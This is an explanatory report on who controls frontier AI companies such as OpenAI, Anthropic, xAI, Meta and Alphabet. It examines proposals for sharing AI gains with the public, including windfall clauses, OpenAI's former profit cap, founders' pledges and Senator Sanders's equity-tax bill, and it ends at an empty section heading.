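# Can governments make AI companies share their gains? Control of AI companies' leaders and proposals to spread the wealth

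## The companies, the people who control them, and what "sharing the gains" can mean

Frontier AI companies train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Five American companies matter most here: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket maker, SpaceX). Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic together at more than $2.5 trillion. At each of the five, one person or a small group can choose most of the board, and so can decide who runs the company. In June 2026 President Donald Trump and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both backed some form of public ownership of such companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been pitching a version of the idea to officials for months, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates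 AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). The three disagree on what the public should get and on whether to force the companies to hand it over.

Part of the worry is that income could shift from workers to the owners of AI systems if those systems take over much of the work that people now do. As of July 2026, analysts had found no evidence of widespread labor-market disruption from AI, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Concentration of wealth is already easier to see. The same briefing reports that Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and a few other technology companies with large AI activities make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

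### How a company is governed

A company's owners hold shares of its equity. A share can carry a claim on the profits, a vote, or both. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, usually once a year. The directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approve the largest decisions. Shareholders don't manage the company themselves, but if they dislike how the chief executive runs it, they can elect different directors or sell their shares. Power over a company therefore belongs to its controller, the person or body that can choose most of the directors, even if they own little of the company.

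Where every share has one vote, a controller needs more than half the shares to be sure of keeping control. Founders who raise money from investors rarely keep that many because of dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares to someone else. If a company with N shares issues M more, the percentage held by an owner who buys none of them falls to N/(N + M) of what it was. Anthropic had roughly 17 billion shares before it sold about 1.4 billion new ones in November 2026, so a holder of 2% who bought none ended up with about 1.85%.

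A single sale reduces founders' percentage stakes only slightly, but a long series can leave them with a very small share of the company. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, put the stake of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven co-founders, at roughly 2%. It may be lower. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites a figure of about 240 million shares per co-founder from the company's October filing, which works out to about 1.4%.

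Supervoting shares protect a founder's control from all this. They carry more votes than ordinary shares, often ten each, and founders usually hold them. A founder who owns a fraction f of the company in ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares, has 10f/(10f + 1 − f) of the votes, which is a majority once f exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, for example, controls more than half of Meta's votes while owning less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg and Pau. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of share, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited.

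Anthropic has separated votes from ownership more completely than ten-vote shares can. Its co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. Issuing new shares cannot dilute it. Business partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have a full claim on profits but no votes except where the law requires them. Buyers on the stock exchange get Class A shares, which have both, but Anthropic warned in its filing that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

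Directors have a fiduciary duty, no matter who elects them. This is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue if a director breaches it. A board may give to charity, but under this duty it would risk a lawsuit if it gave half of an ordinary company to the public for nothing in return.

Anthropic and OpenAI have more room than other companies to share their gains because both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before they sell shares to the public, describes a balance between the financial interests of its shareholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly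 for humanity's long-term benefit. But Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders sue over how the directors strike that balance, so nobody else, including the people who stand to benefit from the public purpose, can use that purpose to make either company share its gains.

### Who chooses the directors

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | By what means |
| --- | --- | --- |
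| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | A right to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees | One Class T share, which elects a majority of the board |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Ten-vote shares, which elect a majority of SpaceX's board on their own |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Ten-vote shares, which give him most of the votes |
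| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Ten-vote shares, which give the two founders just over half of the votes |

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company but controls it through its right to appoint directors. At Alphabet, neither founder alone has a majority of the votes.

Musk's position is the simplest. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that Musk would be able to choose a majority of the directors through his ten-vote shares and, for as long as he also held most of the combined vote, all the rest. The draft left his exact percentage blank. Before the share sale he had 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). For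 Meta, the supporters of a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* put Zuckerberg's share of the votes at more than 61%, which is what the formula above gives for a founder with about 13.5% of the equity. (PRI is a network of institutional investors. The resolution asks Meta to move to one vote per share, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat it.)

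Anthropic's row is the one to treat with some caution. The trust counts as the controller because its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect most of the directors. The co-founders' Class F share decides who fills the remaining seats. But Mowshowitz went through the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

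Three of the five AI businesses are part of companies that also do other things. A government that bought or took shares in xAI, or in the AI work at Google or Meta, would also get shares in a rocket, search or social-media business, unless the parent company first split off the AI business.

### The scale of the money

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

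Published valuations of the same company can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion with shares at $97, while another valuation was $1.5 trillion at a lower share price. The two valuations probably count different numbers of shares. Before the sale, Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies about 17 billion shares in all, and a little over 18 billion after the sale. At $97 each, those would be worth nearly $1.8 trillion, so the $1.3 trillion figure presumably leaves some of them out.

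OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so its valuation comes from the price that a few large investors agree to pay. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, described the first part of a funding round in which OpenAI had originally sought up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. A month later, the company was reportedly struggling to close even a reduced round of $20 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The $1.25 trillion figure is therefore much less certain than Anthropic's, which comes from thousands of investors buying and selling its shares every trading day.

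Spending across the sector is similarly large. The Congressional Research Service cites projections of more than $1 trillion in AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including close to $600 billion in the United States. The large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. One investment manager expects about $7.5 trillion in additional spending from 2026 through 2030. This money is being spent on chips, data centers and electricity in the hope of profits later.

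A valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth today, and they may be badly wrong. At the November prices, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic come to about $1.4 trillion, or about $4,000 for each person living in the United States. No government could pay that out next month, because it would first have to sell the shares, and selling that many would push the price down. It could instead hold the shares and wait for dividends, but companies that are still spending heavily (and in OpenAI's case losing money) have little reason to pay them.

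### What can be shared, and by which route

"Sharing the gains" can mean at least four things. The simplest is cash, which a company can pay as a tax, a donation or a dividend. A government can spend cash immediately, but the company must have it to pay, and a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that isn't profitable.

An ownership stake, by contrast, has a price today even if the profits are years away, but the public then bears the risk that they never arrive. Most plans for public ownership put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned pool of investments whose returns fund public spending or payments to citizens. Norway has built one from its oil revenue, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its own.

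Shares in a company can come with or without votes. Anthropic's fund for public benefit holds about 5% of the company in Class N shares, which carry no vote in electing the board. A government stake on those terms would bring in money without changing who controls the company. A stake with votes and board seats would give the government a say in how the company uses its technology, which some people want more than the money and others fear.

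A company can also share access to the technology itself. It can offer free or cheap use of its models, give computing time to universities and hospitals, or publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Access is useful even if the company never earns a profit, and it can reach people in countries that have no power to tax the company and no stake in it.

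Any of these can change hands by promise, by bargain or by compulsion. A promise is voluntary, and the company can change its mind unless it binds itself by contract or makes an irrevocable gift. In a bargain, the government offers something in return, perhaps capital, contracts or permits. Compulsion means a law that the company must obey, if the law survives in court.

The controllers matter a great deal to the first two routes, a promise or a bargain, and much less to the third, a tax, which does not need their consent. Only a board can make a promise or strike a bargain on a company's behalf, and the controller picks the board, so at Meta both routes depend on persuading one man.

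Real cases will not always fit one category, since a company may bargain because it fears compulsion. Altman was discussing a government stake with officials well before Sanders announced his bill, but in any such talks now, both sides know about the bill. Critics also do not always care how the government would get its stake. Lichtenberg reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the idea as nationalization, and that hours later Trump spoke warmly of a public "partnership" in the industry.

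Five positions dominate the debate:

- Supporters of voluntary pledges rely on promises, mostly of cash and ownership, such as the pledge by each of Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their equity.
- Supporters of a compulsory transfer want the law to take ownership and votes together, as Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would do by moving half of the equity of certain AI companies into a public fund.
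- A negotiated public stake, the approach that Altman has pitched, is a bargain over ownership, with or without votes.
- Advocates of cash taxes would compel the companies to pay money, and would leave ownership and votes with the people who have them now.
- Those who rely on markets would use none of the three routes, because they expect competition to spread access through lower prices and are content to let anyone who wants a share of the profits buy one.

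## The case for voluntary pledges: profit caps, windfall clauses and charitable stakes

Supporters of voluntary pledges want companies to promise a share of their profits before they earn any. Such a promise costs shareholders little while enormous profits are still unlikely, and a board can make it without waiting for a legislature. The money can also go to people in other countries. Governments spend most of their tax revenue on their own citizens, so someone in Bangladesh who loses a job to an American AI system would get little or nothing from an American tax on the company that built it. A charity that the company had promised to fund could pay that person directly.

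In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out a possible design for a windfall clause, in which a company binds itself in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. They present the clause as compatible with taxation and would let a well-designed global tax replace it. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argue that the clause has the advantage that supporters need to convince only individual companies, while a tax needs a political majority.

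### How a windfall clause works

What a company owes depends on its yearly pre-tax profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, so the thresholds rise as the world gets richer. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of about 1% of gross world product or more as a windfall. Their illustrative brackets work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The last column shows what a company would owe on profits of 2% of gross world product.

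| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed at a profit of 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% × 1% = 0.009% of gross world product |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% × 20% = 0.2% of gross world product |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing |

The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10.5% of the company's profits. If world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $250 billion. It would always keep more by earning more, since no rate reaches 100%.

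These thresholds are very high. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached even the second bracket, and Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. A company with annual profits of $1.2 trillion, at the edge of a windfall, would owe about $11 billion, less than 1% of its profits. Getting AI companies to share profits of $100 billion a year would require much lower brackets or a tax.

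### Why a company might sign

A company that signs a pledge may win goodwill from customers and find it easier to hire researchers who care how others use their work. If AI puts millions of people out of work while one company earns trillions, voters may demand heavy taxes or nationalization. O'Keefe and colleagues think governments would be less likely to impose either on a company that already shares its profits. They found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor turned the money down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

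A board has to weigh these benefits against the expected cost, which can be small. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion a year. Those payments come to about $649 million today when discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in cash that year (all figures are in 2010 dollars).

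The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, though. If the same windfall is ten years away instead of 41, and its probability is 10%, the expected cost is about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive because a company that sees a windfall coming has much less reason to sign. Investors don't seem to expect one on this scale yet. At a 10% discount rate, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation corresponds to a steady profit of $150 billion a year, which is barely inside the 1% bracket. So a windfall clause is probably still affordable for a frontier AI company, though less of a bargain than it was in 2020.

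### Whether a court would enforce it

Directors' fiduciary duty limits how much a company can give away. Delaware courts expect gifts to charity to be reasonable, and they use the limit on the federal tax deduction (10% of a company's taxable income) as a rough guide. A windfall payment could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the board made it, as it would judge a grant of stock options. Facebook gave Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a small company, but the options were probably worth little when granted. The argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, though probably by less for a public benefit corporation.

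Someone must also be able to sue if the company doesn't pay. Under a windfall clause, this would be the charity or trust due to receive the money. American courts often enforce promises to a charity even if it gave nothing in return, though courts in some states, including California and New York, also want to see that somebody acted on the promise.

English law looks less favorable. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written when he was a law student, John Bridge argued that a company might do better by breaking its promise. If it sells its technology to an outside buyer before the windfall arrives, a judge who doubts that the windfall will ever come may treat the lost payments as speculation and award little or nothing for them. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but not if the charity gave nothing in return or if the order would force the company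 to break its contract with an innocent buyer. Even after the windfall arrives, the company might gain by refusing to pay. In the 2% case above, a company with a 90% chance of losing in court and paying in full would still save an average of $25 billion a year, less its legal costs and the damage to its reputation. Bridge suggests promising a unique class of shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order the delivery of something that money can't replace.

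The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a blunter objection in 2020, in a critique now online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He wrote that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its promise for that year alone. That figure is too high, because the company would owe about $2 trillion under the brackets above, and beyond some point extra lawyers add very little. But Leike is right that resources are mismatched. Someone has to draft the clause today, on a small budget, and anticipate every loophole that a vastly richer company, perhaps under different leaders, might later pay to find.

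### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise like this in 2019, and it lasted about six and a half years. To raise money, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company that could take investment, with the original nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. The nonprofit would get $2 billion if that investment returned $3 billion, but nothing if it returned $900 million.

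OpenAI's profit cap was never as firm as the figure of 100 times suggests. The company negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to offer later investors lower multiples, but it also warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes." In 2023, it arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to press reports collected in a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Compounded, that would raise a limit of 100 times the original investment to almost 250 times within five years.

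By 2025, investors in OpenAI's two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. In a letter that May, Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the work that people do). The October 2025 restructuring kept the nonprofit in control of the company but removed the cap. Investors can now earn unlimited returns, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

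Hardly anyone could hold OpenAI to the original deal. The nonprofit had the clearest claim to the profits above the cap, but its board approved the new terms unanimously. Altman, who runs the company, sits on that board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes to the plan, and Musk sued over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, but members of the public who stood to gain from the cap had no contract they could enforce. A windfall clause would need a recipient independent of the company, or its terms could be changed in the same way.

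### Whether the stake is worth more than the cap

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in place of the cap. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant will give it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

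Defenders of the exchange point out that a charity gets nothing from a profit cap until investors reach it, whereas a stake has value from the first day. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives."

Whether the cap or the 26% stake is better for OpenAI's nonprofit depends on how much the company eventually pays its owners. Call that total V, and let K be the most that investors and employees together could have kept under their caps. With a cap, the nonprofit gets V − K if V is larger than K, and nothing otherwise. With the stake it gets 0.26V, leaving aside the warrant and any dilution. The cap is therefore better for the nonprofit only if V is more than K/0.74, or about 1.35K. Outsiders can't easily estimate K, because OpenAI negotiated the caps individually, but suppose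 it was $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the cap and $312 billion from the stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake.

The stake is therefore a better deal for the nonprofit than the cap if OpenAI becomes a very successful company among several, which is roughly the future Altman described. It is much worse in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap, even if the warrant makes up part of the difference. In 2019 OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. If so, nearly all of that value would have gone to the nonprofit under the cap.

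### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and spent

The OpenAI Foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets. These figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. About $140.2 billion of the total was equity in OpenAI and the other $26.8 billion was rights to further shares.

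At the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," meaning protection against the risks of AI. It gave no time frame, as Newsday noted. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly as early installments of the $25 billion. It also runs a smaller fund for community groups, which gave out its first $50 million in two rounds and has another $50 million for 2026, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

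The Foundation's grants in 2025 came to only about $41 million, or one dollar for every $4,000 of its year-end assets, though it had held its stake for only two months by then. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

That is a large sum and in line with what the Foundation said in March, but it is only about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets. American law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and so has no such minimum. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. A new charity needs time to hire staff, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly. Still,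 Taylor argued that the money would be available before AGI arrives, and that will matter only if the Foundation spends much faster.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Founders can also promise to give away their own shares without a board's approval. At the $83 price of the November share sale, the Anthropic co-founders' pledges to donate 80% of their equity would be worth about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion in all, not far below the original value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

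Some personal pledges are much more binding than others. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise more than half of their wealth to charity, is not binding. The Founders Pledge, by contrast, commits technology entrepreneurs to give away a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Nobody can force a founder to give unless they have signed a binding commitment or already handed over the shares. Anthropic's fund for public benefit already holds its shares, worth about $70 billion at the same price.

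The founders also choose who gets the money. They could honor the pledge in full without losing any power by keeping their joint Class F share, which carries a majority of the votes on most matters.

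## The case for a compulsory transfer of shares to the public

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to take half the equity and half the votes of large AI companies rather than rely on pledges. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would impose an equity tax that companies pay by issuing new shares to the government instead of paying cash. Law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed the idea in *Sharing the Algorithm*, and Polcz helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*.

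Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors a day after its introduction. It was still in committee in August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Its details still matter because several would work differently from how Sanders and his critics describe them.

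### Whether the public has a claim on AI companies

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that AI models learned from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He calls this accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil" and wants Americans to share in the proceeds as Alaskans share in their state's oil revenue.

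Bearer-Friend and Polcz base their version of the argument more on law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had pirated about 500,000 books. There are more than a billion websites, and most of their owners will never sue. If they all did, Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the damages could exceed a trillion dollars and might bankrupt the industry. A tax would instead compensate the public as a whole, though a novelist would get no more than someone who has never written anything. The bill also doesn't release the companies from copyright claims, so they could end up paying twice.

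Critics reply that all production uses inherited knowledge. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* conceded that everything people create draws on earlier human experience, "including Sanders's three houses," but denied that this entitles anyone to take one of the houses. A drug company relies on two centuries of published chemistry, yet few people conclude that the public should own half the company.

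Supporters can answer that AI companies copied particular works on an enormous scale, whereas human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for the books they learn from. That difference is real, but it turns the claim into a debt for unpaid copying, which the companies would owe mainly to the people they copied. It also gives little indication of how large that debt is. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a later essay by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, argues that the models would be worthless without the public's data. They would also be worthless without chips or electricity, but AI companies pay the suppliers of those a price rather than giving them half of the company.

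The comparison with oil is also imperfect. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's bill addresses this by declaring AI "a public resource," which assumes the point in dispute.

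The collective-knowledge argument is a fair reason to think AI companies owe the public something, but it doesn't establish that they owe half or that they should pay in shares. The journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, accepts the premise but would rather tax the companies in cash. He worries that a fund would make hundreds of millions of Americans feel that their interests lie with the AI industry.

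### Why shares instead of cash

The argument for taking shares is more practical, since a company with no cash can still issue them. Young technology companies often lose money for years, as Amazon and Uber did, so they owe no tax on profits while their founders become very rich. Each Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the November sale price, but American income tax generally applies to such a gain only when the owner sells.

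New shares also dilute every existing owner, wherever they live. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give the example of a Saudi sovereign wealth fund invested in an American AI company. The United States would struggle to tax the fund directly, but it can reduce the value of the fund's stake. If the company as a whole is worth the same after the tax as before, each owner loses half the value of their stake, so the co-founder's $20 billion becomes $10 billion.

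The transfer would halve every existing shareholder's stake, including those already held for the public's benefit. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI would fall to 13%, and the public-benefit fund's 5% of Anthropic to 2.5%. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* raises the objection that ordinary savers would lose as well, because pension funds and retirement accounts own many of the companies involved.

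Sanders, though, considers money the lesser aim. He said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that 50% representation at every major AI company was "the more important point." A regulator often learns of a decision after a company has made it, while a director can see the plans and object beforehand. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also value this influence and hope it would make boards take problems such as racial bias in AI systems more seriously. Sanders went much further than their article, which underlies his bill but did not envision a controlling stake.

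### Which companies would owe the tax

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business, counting affiliated companies together. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company above that threshold would owe the tax even if it lost billions. Four kinds of activity count as AI business.

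| Activity | What the bill covers | Who would probably owe the tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations | OpenAI, Anthropic, and cloud companies that sell access to such models |
| AI data centers | Sites that develop or run AI at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have very power-dense or liquid-cooled equipment | Amazon, Microsoft, and perhaps some bitcoin mines |
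| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, and products containing chips, for AI data centers or for training and running AI at scale | Nvidia, and makers of servers and network switches |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence | Makers of warehouse robots and self-driving trucks |

The computing threshold, which the Treasury would adjust every year, applies only to AI services, so a robot maker could owe half of its equity without having trained a large model. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered taxing chipmakers, but suggested covering only suppliers that get more than a certain portion of their revenue from AI companies. The bill has no such test, so a large electronics company would qualify on $201 million of AI sales even if those sales were 1% of its business. The collective-knowledge argument is weakest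 for these suppliers, since a company that makes network switches has not copied other people's writing.

The tax also applies all at once, so a company with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half of its equity. Investors who expect a new company to succeed would also expect to lose half of their stake, so they would need roughly twice the return they now require before investing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that an equity tax would reduce investment in AI, but think the harms of AI are large enough to justify it.

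### Separating AI from everything else

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI business into a new company, and the fund would take half of that company only. Axios doubts that anyone can still separate AI from the rest of a large technology company, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. Google, for example, uses AI in its search engine.

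The bill would bar an AI company from owning shares in any other kind of business, lending to one or taking part in a joint venture with one. The company also could not share an officer or director with such a business, so Zuckerberg would have to choose between running Meta's AI company and running Facebook. No entity engaged in another business could hold an AI company. The bill doesn't define "hold," which may mean "control," but on a literal reading Google and Amazon would have to sell their shares in Anthropic.

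The timing is also muddled. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete, while the next imposes it on the separated company no later than the 90-day deadline. If Google missed the deadline, the tax would apply to a company that did not exist yet.

To stop companies from avoiding it by moving abroad, the bill treats some foreign companies as American for tax purposes. Suppose a new Irish company buys Anthropic. It would still count as American if Anthropic's former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its employees, payroll, assets or income were there. A company with substantial business in its new home country could escape both tests. The rule doesn't cover rivals that were foreign from the start.

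### How the transfer would work

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares, each with one vote, and its founder owns 600 million of them. The bill requires the company to give the fund newly issued shares, so it must issue another 1 billion for the fund to hold half of the new total of 2 billion. The founder keeps the same 600 million shares, but their portion of the votes falls from 60% to 30%. The fund has 50%, and the other shareholders have 20%.

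With exactly half of the votes, the fund would tie if every other shareholder voted with the founder. But some small shareholders never vote, so in an ordinary election, in which the candidates with the most votes win, the fund could probably fill every seat on the board. Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board, but the bill requires the fund to elect as many directors as its shares allow.

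The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion to the existing shares. This matters a great deal at companies with supervoting shares. Suppose Meta's separated AI company kept Meta's share structure, with Zuckerberg holding 13.5% of the equity in ten-vote shares and 61% of the votes. If the fund received only one-vote shares, it would own half of the company but have 31% of the votes to Zuckerberg's 42%. If it instead held half of each class, it would have 50% of the votes and he would have about 30%.

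The tax would also apply to shares issued later. Whenever the company sold a share to an investor or gave one to an employee, it would have to give another to the fund, which would keep its 50% stake without paying anything. If the law had already applied to Anthropic when it raised about $118 billion last November, the fund would have owned half of the new cash, and the existing private owners would have lost about $59 billion in value to it. They would have gained overall only if each dollar raised added more than two dollars to the company's value. For companies that need huge sums for data centers, this dilution might be a bigger problem than the original transfer, and it would give them a strong reason to borrow instead.

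A company that underpaid would owe at least enough shares to raise the fund's stake to 60%, a majority. In the example above, it would issue 1.5 billion shares instead of 1 billion. The penalty for not filing a tax return is only $1 million. To find companies that don't file, the government would use reports from their customers. Businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products would have to report their purchases, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to argue in court that the tax is an unconstitutional taking of their property.

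### Shares that exist only once

Some of the most important shares in AI companies are single shares with special powers. The bill doesn't mention them, but it requires the fund to hold half of every class of shares and overrides any charter limit on how many a company can issue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board with a single Class T share, so the company would apparently have to issue an identical one to the fund. The trust and the fund would then each have half the votes in that class. Neither could elect those directors without the other, and the bill has no way to break a tie.

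The fund would also get a new Class F share to match the co-founders' single one. The 50.1% of votes that the existing share carries on most matters presumably belongs to the class, since two shares can't each have 50.1%. The co-founders and the fund would then each have about 25% of the votes from this class, and the fund would have about another 25% from its half of the ordinary voting shares. The co-founders would therefore lose their majority, and the trust, which exists to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, would lose its power to choose most of the directors alone.

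At OpenAI, the fund's say over who becomes a director would depend on the source of the Foundation's power to appoint them. The bill defines equity in a corporation as its stock. If the power is attached to a class of stock, the fund would get half of that class. If it comes from a contract or a charter clause that names the Foundation, the share transfer would not give the fund any of that power, and the government might own half of OpenAI without choosing a single director. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote that the plan guarantees the fund board seats, but the bill gives it only the seats that its shares can elect. Other companies could exploit this gap by moving control from shares into contracts before the tax took effect.

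### Who would use the public's votes

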